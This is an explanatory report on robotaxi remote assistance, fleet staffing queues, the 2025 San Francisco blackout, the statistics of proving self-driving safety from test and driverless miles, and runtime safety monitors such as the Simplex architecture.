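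The narrative in that report does not mention a remote assistant. Koopman writes in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that the car moved because a remote operator gave it an incorrect command, and explains elsewhere that the assistant had told the car the light was green.

The car accepted a false answer about the light but used its own sensors to avoid hitting the moped. Waymo can fairly say that the software remained in charge of avoiding a collision, but the rider still fell while braking for a car that should not have been in the junction.

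### Whether an assistant is a driver

Waymo says its remote assistants only advise, while the automated system drives and remains responsible for safety. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited its remote assistance programme and concluded that it followed the industry's best-practice guide, including the guide's distinction between assistance and remote driving. The audit is evidence that Waymo follows this distinction, but it doesn't show whether the distinction is the right one.

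Koopman argues that anyone whose input can directly cause a crash is in some sense a driver, and that current remote assistance should probably count as driving whenever it involves moving the car. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, he imagines a vehicle that follows a fixed track, so that the person on board controls only its speed. The person mistakes a red light for green, presses the accelerator and causes a crash. Most people would call that person a driver, even without a steering wheel. The San Francisco assistant also mistook a red light for green, but gave the car a wrong answer instead of pressing a pedal.

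One objection to treating remote assistants as drivers is that too many other people would count as drivers too. A passenger who says "it's green" can also cause a crash, but we normally blame the driver, who could have looked. For the same reason, there is good reason to hold the automated system responsible when it can check the assistant's answer itself. When it can't, the assistant is more like someone guiding a driver who cannot see the light. Companies could help settle who is responsible by disclosing, for each type of question, whether the car can act on a human answer that its own sensors do not support.

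The dispute also affects how a car is classified. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, suggests that a Waymo car may drop from level 4 to level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it seeks help. Level 2 fits poorly, because it requires a person to supervise the driving throughout, and Waymo's assistants see only the request they are answering. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, says the level depends on what the car does while it waits. A system that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition is level 4. Smith had urged a minimum standard for that condition in SAE's definitions for four years before Waymo cars appeared to stop in junctions and traffic lanes during a San Francisco power cut. He argues that those traffic jams show why the standard is needed.

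Whether the law calls the remote person a driver can determine who is liable. Yoshida reports in *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question* that if it does, traffic offences and drink-driving rules may apply to that person, and the employer may be liable for their negligence. People could still sue over defects in the car or its software. Koopman does not want companies to shift the blame for every crash onto easily replaced assistants, some of them in other countries. Waymo immediately withdraws an assistant's certification after a mistake and requires retraining. That may keep the same person from repeating the error, but the next assistant's answer will have just as much authority over the car.

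### When the car does not ask

In Austin, and in San Francisco by Koopman's account, the car involved a person before it moved. But Koopman thinks many robotaxi incidents happen because the car fails to recognise that it needs help. If unusually coloured clothing prevents the software from detecting a pedestrian, it has no reason to request help. Cars from two companies have driven into freshly poured concrete because the markings around it differed too much from those in their training data. More assistants or faster connections would not have helped unless the cars had sent a request.

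A car can also act before a remote assistant answers. Koopman gives the example of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a former rival of Waymo. The car hit a woman and then, without waiting for remote help, dragged her while trying to move to a safer place. Waymo wrote that its cars, too, should pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not a person has confirmed the collision. Pulling over is safe only if the car can tell that nobody is trapped underneath.

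Even if a car requests help promptly, a remote assistant may respond too late to prevent a crash. Koopman accepts that ten seconds may be enough for someone to take over on an empty, straight road. In a confusing emergency, he thinks a person might need 45 seconds or a minute. A remote person, with poor video and no feel for the car's movement, might need even longer. These are estimates, but even ten seconds is too long for most emergencies in traffic. Koopman concludes that a remote person may be reliable only after the car has made itself stable.

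On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl who had come out quickly from between two stopped vehicles. The car braked by itself before the impact and stopped in its lane almost immediately after it. A remote assistant then called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl reported minor injuries. Waymo wrote to Markey that remote assistance is not meant for avoiding collisions as they develop, and that the system in the car has to do that alone.

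## How many remote assistants a fleet needs

One remote assistant can serve many cars because each car needs help only occasionally. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. With the same number of assistants, its larger October fleet would have one for every 57.

Keeping 70 people on duty day and night takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 290 full-time jobs. Putting a safety driver in every moving car would take roughly 5,000. Spread across four million miles a week, the assistants' time comes to less than 11 seconds per mile, even if they are never idle. A safety driver averaging 20 miles an hour spends 180 seconds on each mile.

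Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars but have since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. Waymo has far more cars per assistant, which rules out constant supervision. About 1,200 of its 3,000 cars are moving at an average moment, or 17 per assistant, and nobody can watch 17 cars at once. The same commentary takes the ratio as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone, but the ratio doesn't show how often they request help. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants could handle one request for about every three miles the fleet drives.

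### Why the ratio is not enough

The number of assistants a fleet needs depends on its load, which is the average number of people who would be busy if someone answered every request at once. To find it, multiply the number of requests per minute by the average minutes spent on each. Waymo's fleet drives about 400 miles a minute, so the same 70 people and 3,000 cars could have very different loads:

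| Miles per request | Time per request | Requests per minute | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 seconds | 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 12 minutes | 4 | 48 |
| 4 | 30 seconds | 100 | 50 |

These rates are invented, because the companies keep the real ones secret. Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing, and that it measures how long each assistant takes.

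Waymo also wrote that better software has reduced the number of requests per mile. If so, each assistant can serve more cars without making them wait longer. But a company could reach the same ratio of cars to assistants by letting cars wait longer or by raising the threshold at which they request help, and outsiders could not tell the difference from the ratio alone.

### Requests that cannot wait

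Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, calculated how many people a fleet would need if they had to answer some requests immediately. In their hypothetical system, a remote supervisor takes control of an automated car while it merges onto a highway. This is remote driving, which Waymo's assistants don't do.

The system calls a supervisor only if the merging car and a car already on the highway could both reach the merge point within a set time. Hickert and colleagues used 5 to 8 seconds, the time people needed to take control safely in an earlier experiment. To be cautious, they assume that each car accelerates as hard as it can. A car with speed *v* and maximum acceleration *a* can then cover

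*d* = *vt* + ½*at*²

in *t* seconds. At 30 metres per second, with an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, that is 272 metres in 8 seconds. Once called, the supervisor handles the whole merge, which takes 15 to 60 seconds including the time to understand the scene.

If every supervisor is busy, the car merges without one. The share of requests that find nobody free is

*P*ₖ = (*A*ᵏ / *k*!) / (1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*ᵏ/*k*!)

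*k* is the number of supervisors, and *k*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *k*. The load *A*, which Hickert and colleagues write as λ/μ, is the number of requests per minute (λ) divided by the number one supervisor can handle per minute (μ). Each term in the denominator is proportional to the chance that a particular number of supervisors are busy, from none to all *k*. The numerator is the last of these terms, so the fraction is the chance that all *k* supervisors are busy. The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang published this formula in 1917 to work out how many telephone lines an exchange needed.

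The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate. Hickert and colleagues also assume that handling times follow an exponential distribution, which they note is unrealistic because it includes many merges that take almost no time. This matters little here, since the Erlang formula gives the same answer for any distribution with the same average. They also require λ to be smaller than μ, which would limit the load to less than one busy supervisor. This condition is unnecessary because requests that arrive when no supervisor is free leave the system instead of piling up. Their own examples exceed this limit. If 10,000 vehicles an hour join the highway, 30% of them are automated, and 40% of those need a supervisor for 30 seconds, the load is 10.

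For a team of 70 who take 30 seconds per request, the formula gives:

| Requests per minute | Load | Share that find nobody free |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 35 | 1 in 16 million |
| 100 | 50 | 0.14%, or 1 in 730 |
| 140 | 70 | 9% |
| 300 | 150 | 54% |

If a fleet with 70 remote assistants normally gets 100 requests a minute, tripling the requests makes each one about 400 times as likely to find nobody free. Adding 17 assistants helps far more at the normal load than during the surge. With 87 assistants, fewer than one request in a million finds nobody free at 100 a minute, but 43% still do at 300 a minute.

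The formula also shows why a team needs spare capacity. Hickert and colleagues estimate that one person could supervise every highway merge for 18 cars if each car had one 60-second merge per 18-minute trip. When they include driving on other roads, they estimate up to 52 cars in one passage and 66 in another. These estimates assume that a new merge begins exactly when the last one ends. If merges came at random, a lone supervisor with 18 cars on the highway would miss about half of them while busy with others. Even 70 supervisors sharing 1,260 cars would miss 9%. A team of 87 could miss fewer than one in a million if it served about 900 cars, or roughly ten per supervisor.

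A missed request doesn't necessarily lead to a crash. The system calls a supervisor whenever a collision is physically possible, and most highway drivers will not accelerate as hard as they can towards a merging car.

### Why large teams do better

Suppose a company splits its 70 people and 100 requests a minute equally between ten cities, giving each city seven people and a load of 5. The share of requests that find nobody free rises from 0.14% to 12%. Each city would need 13 people, or 130 in total, to bring that share back to its original level.

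A large team needs proportionally less spare capacity than a small one because random ups and downs in requests partly cancel out. The standard deviation of the number of requests in progress is roughly the square root of the load. At a load of 5 that is about 2.2, or 45% of the average, while at a load of 50 it is about 7, or 14%.

For this reason, Hickert and colleagues combine the requests from all the highway entrances into one stream. In their model, ten entrances with 1,000 vehicles an hour each need the same number of supervisors as 100 entrances with 100 each. Waymo's shared pool has the same advantage, and if one of Waymo's four centres fails, the system moves the work to another. But certification divides the pool, because not every assistant can take every type of request.

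### How cooperating cars could reduce the work

Hickert and colleagues found that the work of supervising merges could shrink as automated cars become more common, if those already on the highway helped others to join. Without that help, more automated cars would mean more merges to supervise. A cooperating car shares its planned path and slows down when necessary to open a gap. This also holds back the human drivers behind it, so only those between it and the merge point can still create a conflict.

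In one of their examples, 16 vehicles share a ring-shaped road that stands in for a long highway. Each vehicle could reach a tenth of the ring within the time limit, so without cooperation each human-driven car has a 10% chance of triggering a request. The second column below gives their results with cooperation. The other columns are calculated from it by adding up the chances for all the human-driven cars and assuming that the vehicles joining the road have the same mix.

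| Cooperating cars out of 16 | Chance that a given human-driven car triggers a request | Chance that any of them does (upper limit) | Supervised merges per 1,000 vehicles joining (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | 90% | 112 |
| 6 | 4.9% | 49% | 183 |
| 10 | 4.0% | 24% | 149 |
| 15 | 3.2% | 3% | 30 |

The work is heaviest when somewhat under half the cars are automated, because there are then many automated cars to supervise and still many human drivers to cause conflicts. Beyond that share, the total work falls even though there are more automated cars.

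One supervisor for every 47 automated cars could cover 99.9999% of the merges that need supervision if 30% of cars cooperate, according to MIT News' *Exploring new methods for increasing safety and reliability of autonomous vehicles*. Hickert and colleagues found that the same number of supervisors would cover just over 90% if the cars didn't cooperate. The similarity to Waymo's ratio is a coincidence, since these supervisors would drive the cars themselves, but only during merges.

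The result comes from mathematical analysis, without road tests or detailed traffic simulation. It assumes a single lane, free-flowing traffic with no regular congestion at the merge point, and cars that can open a gap without endangering anyone behind them. Companies would also have to let their cars coordinate with competitors' cars, unless one company ran most of the cars. The supervisor would have to take over a car at highway speed, through a delayed video link, as safely as an attentive driver on board. The evidence on takeovers gives little reason to expect that. Opening a gap may still be useful without a supervisor, because it removes the conflict that a person would otherwise have to manage.

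### Requests that can wait

If a car has stopped safely, its request can wait in a queue when all the assistants are busy, so the Erlang formula no longer applies. The queue eventually clears if requests arrive more slowly than the team can answer them, but keeps growing if they arrive faster.

At 30 seconds per request, 70 people can answer 140 requests a minute. If 300 arrive a minute, the backlog grows by 160 every minute. After five minutes, 800 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait nearly six minutes for an answer. When the rate drops back to 100 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 40 a minute and takes another 20 minutes to clear.

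The backlog has a limit, because a car that is already waiting for an answer doesn't send the same request again. But while it waits in a traffic lane, it can block other cars, which may then need help too.

Zoox tries to act before a long queue forms. It wrote to Markey that it tracks how busy its staff are and, if necessary, calls in more people, moves requests to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Making fewer cars available works only if the company acts early, since cars already on the road still have to reach a place to stop.

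### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company had introduced these checks early in its deployment, out of caution.

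The timeline below combines accounts from the trade publication Smart Cities Dive, a regulatory filing by Waymo (2026), and the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 p.m. | The main power failure begins. It peaks about two hours later. |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car to let other crews in. |
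| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level, and answers slow down. |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out. A stopped Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes. |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later. |
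| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day. |

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted stoppages as cars. Waymo at first declined to give any number, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later, Waymo reported in a filing that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had 1,593 stoppages, nearly two per car. California defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help.

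In more than 96% of the stoppages, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the others, of which SFCTA counted at least 63. Waymo pointed out that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as congestion, and that some of the cars its staff retrieved were parked out of the way. Waymo has not published how long the stoppages lasted.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If each crossing had needed a 30-second check and they had been spread evenly over the five hours before Waymo suspended service, the checks would have kept only 12 people busy. The trouble must therefore have had another cause, perhaps bursts of requests, checks that took much longer than 30 seconds, or too few available people. Waymo's figure of 70 assistants dates from two months later and covers every city it served.

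The cars' behaviour also kept the backlog from clearing as it usually would. Waymo says most requests normally leave the queue because the car resolves the question before an assistant answers. At the dark signals, cars that had asked for confirmation waited until they got it.

The Erlang formula would not have predicted this surge from data on ordinary days, because it assumes that one car's request doesn't make another's more likely. Pooling normally works because requests are independent in this way, but here one power failure led hundreds of cars to send the same request at about the same time. A surge in one city can also delay answers in other cities that share the same assistants, unless the company keeps some assistants in reserve.

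Emergency services waited in a second queue. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes. One person stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Those dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved blocked public transit vehicles, one of which was 41 minutes late. The city believes it undercounted because its staff put emergencies ahead of paperwork.

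The blackout was unusually large, but the hotline had failed before. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company.

### Fewer questions or more people

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of questions its cars send to remote assistants. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, which warns its cars that signals there may be dark. A Waymo manager told city leaders that cars in such an area "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner.

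Marking an area once could help more than a large increase in staff, because it can replace thousands of separate answers and the work doesn't grow with the number of cars. At 300 requests a minute, a team would need more than 150 people just to stop the backlog from growing. Keeping 100 extra people on duty around the clock would take 420 full-time jobs, and most of those people would have little to do on a normal day.

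In exchange, the cars lose a second opinion when junctions are most confusing. Some signals in a blackout area may still work, and police directed traffic by hand at some San Francisco junctions. A general notice about the area doesn't identify these junctions, so the car has to work out which they are or ask a remote assistant. A mistake in the notice could also affect every car in the area.

Whether this makes the cars less safe depends on how often assistants used to stop a car from making a dangerous crossing. If they did so once in 1,000 checks, and all 7,000 crossings had included a check, removing the checks would have allowed seven dangerous crossings that day. If they did so once in a million, the checks would have prevented almost none while helping to block the streets. Waymo has not published this rate. Removing checks also removes some errors, because assistants sometimes give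 wrong answers, as they did about the school bus and the red light.

The notice also works only for blackouts. An earthquake, a flood or a mobile network failure would lead to different requests for help, and a network failure could stop the cars from sending any. Bilal Mahmood, one of the city supervisors who called a hearing on the blackout, wants Waymo to be able to add workers quickly in an emergency, The Voice of San Francisco reported. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say when it would have more staff to improve its response times.

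A larger fleet could make such surges easier or harder to absorb, depending on where the new cars are. If Waymo reached its reported goal of 20,000 cars and kept one assistant on duty for every 43, it would have about 465 assistants, who could answer 930 requests a minute. If the normal rate grew with the fleet, from 100 to 667 requests a minute, the team could absorb an extra 200 a minute from one city. But if most of the new cars were in San Francisco, a blackout there could add more than 1,000 requests a minute, and the larger team would fall behind too. SFMTA has asked California to require emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet, with updates whenever the fleet or its service area grows.

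## What supervised test miles can prove about safety

The older plan for driverless cars was to test them on public roads with safety drivers, and remove the drivers once the record showed that the software was safe. Each time a safety driver took over, engineers would work out whether the car would have crashed without help. Google's project, which later became Waymo, drove about 1.3 million miles this way between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes. Nobody died, but American drivers would also cover that distance without a death about 99 times in 100.

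In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, calculated how many test miles it would take to show that self-driving cars are safe. Showing this from death rates would take far more miles than any test fleet of the time could drive.

### Why deaths are too rare to count

If a car has a probability *r* of killing someone in each mile, independently of every other mile, its chance of driving *n* miles with no deaths is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r*, the test has to be long enough that a car with rate *r* would get through it without a death only 5% of the time:

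(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *r*). The top of this fraction is about −3 and, when *r* is tiny, the bottom is very nearly −*r*, so

*n* ≈ 3 / *r*

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which makes *n* about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. With a safety driver in each car, that is 11 million hours of watching, or 5,500 years of full-time work for one person.

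The minimum is 275 million miles, which assumes that nobody dies during the test. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. A safe car could easily fail the 275-million-mile test. A car twice as safe as the average driver has only a 22% chance of completing it without a death, and a car ten times as safe has about a 75% chance.

The death rate from human driving also changes. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), 1.34 in 2022. At the 2022 rate, 224 million miles would be enough, because the cars would only have to match worse human driving.

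### Why showing an improvement takes longer

Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to show that self-driving cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the self-driving cars about 43. But the self-driving count would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.6 (the square root of 43). A gap of 11 deaths is only just large enough to rule out luck, and even cars that really are 20% safer would pass this test only half the time. Raising their chance of passing to 80% would take 11 billion miles. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion.

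More frequent events need fewer miles, as Kalra and Paddock's results show:

| What the test would show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
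| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers (80% chance of passing) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), a reply to the RAND study on a mailing list for safety engineers, therefore suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars, so fewer crashes should mean fewer deaths. By Bishop's reading of RAND's graph, a hundred cars could drive enough miles in a year. But driverless cars may have different kinds of crashes. If they had half as many crashes as human drivers, but each was three times as likely to kill someone, deaths would rise by half.

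### Why disengagement counts mislead

A crash record from supervised driving reflects the combined performance of the car and the safety driver. If software would kill someone once every 10 million miles on its own, and safety drivers prevented 19 of every 20 deaths, the test fleet would have one death per 200 million miles, about half the human rate. Without the safety drivers, the same software would kill people at about nine times the human rate.

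Companies therefore also count disengagements, the takeovers that California requires them to report. These are common enough to measure quickly.

The number of disengagements depends heavily on how cautious the safety driver is. One driver may take over whenever a cyclist looks unsteady, while another waits to see whether the car slows down. With identical software, the first driver could record ten times as many disengagements while running the safer test. If a company used the count to decide when to remove its safety drivers, those drivers might also feel pressure to wait longer before taking over. The count can fall because the software improved, but also because the roads were easier or the drivers trusted the car too much.

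When a safety driver takes over, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Engineers can simulate it, but the result depends on how they expect other road users, such as a cyclist, to react. At Waymo's 2025 average of one disengagement per 19,234 miles, software without a safety driver would match the human death rate if one disengagement in about 4,800 had prevented a death. If it was one in 480, the software would be ten times as deadly as human drivers. The number of disengagements would be the same in both cases, and it leaves out dangers that the safety driver missed.

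*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements to predict how often they would occur in future. A longer study, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), recommended such forecasts for planning tests but argued against basing safety claims on them. A downward trend in disengagements can also hide an update that makes the car less reliable. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that reliability may not improve with every version, so each version needs some road testing of its own.

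### Whether old miles count for new software

RAND's formulas assume that *r* stays the same throughout the test, but developers keep retraining their software. A strict rule would count only miles driven by the version under assessment, as *Safety Case Templates* requires, because further training can undo what a network has already learned, as in Pong. But even Waymo's whole fleet, at four million miles a week, would then have to run one version for 16 months to reach 275 million miles, and the company would have to hold back improvements for all that time.

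One reason to count earlier miles is that a new version usually has much in common with the last one, including the sensors, much of the training data and the tests it had to pass. Another is that Waymo's record has stayed good through many updates. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that its driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers. Earlier studies put the reduction at 64% in 2017, when the cars still had safety drivers, and 55% in 2024. The methods differed, but the results give no sign that updates have generally made the cars worse.

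Zhao, Salako and colleagues offer a way to use earlier evidence without treating it as proof. Before the road test, an assessor states a probability θ that the car already meets an ambitious target, a death rate of at most ε. The assessor may base θ on simulation, design checks or experience with similar systems. If nobody dies in *n* miles, the probability that the true rate is below an acceptable limit *p* is at least

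θe^(−ε*n*) / [θe^(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*pn*)]

This is the worst case consistent with the assessor's belief, in which the car either barely meets the target or barely exceeds the limit. If the limit *p* is the human death rate and the target ε is a hundredth of it, an assessor who starts 90% sure needs about 69 million miles without a death to become 95% sure. One who starts 50% sure needs about 273 million, so the saving depends on having good reasons for the initial 90%.

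*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends this approach to a car that moves from winter to summer driving. In its example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The paper keeps the software fixed and leaves software updates for later work. Updates are probably harder, because weather records can support the belief that summer is safer, but nobody can tell from a retrained network's parameters that it is no worse than before.

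### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo has now driven about the minimum distance RAND calculated for deaths, without anyone supervising from the driver's seat. At 20 miles an hour, safety drivers would have needed about 6,800 working years to cover the same distance. These miles also show how the cars perform when no safety driver can intervene, although the cars still had remote assistance. But Waymo could not have used these miles to justify removing the safety drivers, because it had to remove them before it could drive the miles. Waymo says it makes such decisions through its safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe.

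Waymo's analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It includes all crashes in which anyone was injured, in or outside the car, regardless of fault. The cars had 0.67 of these crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Over the full distance, that is about 182 crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,023 expected with human drivers. The cars had 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected with human drivers.

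The Waymo figures come from crash reports that federal rules require, and the human figures come from police records and traffic estimates for the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. It also raises the human injury figure because police never learn of an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

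The improvement varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, from 404 to 15, while front-to-rear crashes fell by only 48%, from 169 to 88. Most of the remaining crashes are therefore of a type that tends to be less severe, so Bishop's assumption may be cautious for these cars on city streets. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies that file federal reports. It doesn't use mileage, so it cannot show how often the cars crash, but its results are consistent with this pattern.

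Waymo's results combine all its software versions, so a bad release could barely change the total. If one version doubled the injury rate for four weeks, it would add about 11 crashes and lower the overall reduction from 82% to 81%. But injury crashes are frequent enough to check each version separately. In a typical week, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes over the distance Waymo drives, and Waymo's cars have about three. One week of data could therefore show that a new version still has fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but only after that version is on the road.

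### What outside researchers found

Teoh and his co-authors, who published their study through the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), accounted for unreported crashes without raising the human figures. They read the federal reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. In about 50 million driverless miles through 2024, Waymo had 64 of these crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 60% to 75%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

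The two studies give very different crash rates for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. The lower figure averages over the whole urban area and does not add unreported crashes, which probably explains most of the difference. The exact size of the reduction is therefore uncertain, but Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 is below both benchmarks and about half the lower one.

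The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to injure. This makes the injury figures look somewhat better but cannot explain the whole result, because airbags deploy in empty Waymo cars too, and crashes with any airbag deployment also fell by 82%. Another objection is that many people drive old cars with fewer safety features. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims for the driverless cars with claims for newer human-driven ones. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles.

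Teoh and colleagues also note that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Self-driving cars could be safer than that average and still be less safe than an attentive, sober driver. Data on how far attentive, sober people drive are too poor for a direct comparison.

### Deaths and new conditions

Waymo says it does not report deaths separately because it has not yet driven far enough for a reliable comparison. A rough check is possible with IIHS data, which show that human drivers in the comparison areas had about 2.2 involvements in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, counting every vehicle in each crash. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. If they were in only one, that would show a lower rate than human drivers' with 95% confidence, but two would be slightly too many. Deaths have probably fallen too,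 given the large fall in serious injuries, but the injury data do not show by how much.

The record also covers only some kinds of driving. Both studies exclude freeways, and none of Waymo's five cities gets much snow. The company cannot adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. Crash statistics also leave out some harm, such as the 40-minute ambulance delay during the San Francisco blackout. Waymo does not assume that its record transfers fully to a new place. It is starting in Munich with drivers at the wheel and will not carry paying passengers there until late 2027, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Have 16 Times Fewer Serious Crashes Than You*.

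Other developers cannot rely on Waymo's results either. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that no other company in its data publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Electrek reported that Tesla had driven about 380,000 miles without a supervisor by late July 2026. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have one or two injury crashes over that distance, so even a crash-free record would prove very little.

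## Automatic monitors and safe stopping in place of a human reaction

Crash statistics can show that a fleet is safe on average, but they can't stop a particular car's software from making a mistake. In a test car, the safety driver is supposed to catch the mistake, but people in experiments took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over. A computer can check a car's next move in a few thousandths of a second, without the lapses in attention that people have. Engineers therefore add a runtime monitor, software that checks the driving system during operation and can override it.

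A monitor as complicated as the driving system would be just as hard to trust. But stopping safely is a much simpler job than driving well. The usual design lets a learned system drive and gives control to a simpler program when danger is near. Engineers can work out in advance what the simpler program will do, and sometimes prove it mathematically. They can't yet do that for the large neural networks that drive these cars.

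### The Simplex architecture

The standard version of this design, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s and has three parts:

1. A complex controller does the normal driving. In a self-driving car this is the learned policy, and nobody has to prove anything about it.
2. A fallback controller does less, but does it predictably. It might only brake and stay in its lane.
3. A decision module checks each action that the complex controller proposes and either lets it through or gives control to the fallback.

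*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls. The pupil can drive as long as the instructor can still step in.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that a monitor can switch too late if it predicts the car's path only a short way ahead and waits until that path leads to a collision. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary lorry at 30 metres per second. A monitor that looks one second ahead predicts a collision only when the lorry is 30 metres away. Stopping takes 64 metres, even with hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, so the car still hits the lorry at about 22 metres per second (49 mph).

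A safe rule has to check whether the fallback could still prevent a crash after the next action. Miller and colleagues use the term "recoverable set" for the situations in which it could. At 30 metres per second, the car is in this set if the lorry is more than 64 metres away. If the monitor checks 20 times a second, the car travels 1.5 metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch to the fallback when the lorry is about 66 metres away. If the brakes and the monitor work as designed, the car then can't hit the lorry, whatever the learned policy proposes.

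This rule can also interrupt driving that would have been safe, because the policy may have been about to change lanes. Miller and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find better switching rules for simulated aircraft. In most of their scenarios, the untrusted controller stayed in charge for significantly longer under the new rules without causing a crash.

### Reachable sets

A single predicted path is not enough, because the car may not follow it exactly. The tyres may slip, or the car may be going slightly faster than its sensors measure. The reachable set contains every state the car could reach during a given time, allowing for all such errors within stated limits. On a map it looks like a corridor that starts at the car and widens ahead of it. The monitor computes similar corridors for other vehicles. If the car's corridor overlaps another or an obstacle, a collision is possible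 and the fallback takes over.

Programs usually can't calculate the exact corridor, so they cover it with rectangles that extend slightly beyond it. This can cause false alarms, but it can't cause the program to miss a collision that is possible under the model. The program that Musau and colleagues used starts with large rectangles and repeats the calculation with smaller ones while time remains. It calculates one second ahead and has a limit of 25 milliseconds per check, which it occasionally exceeds.

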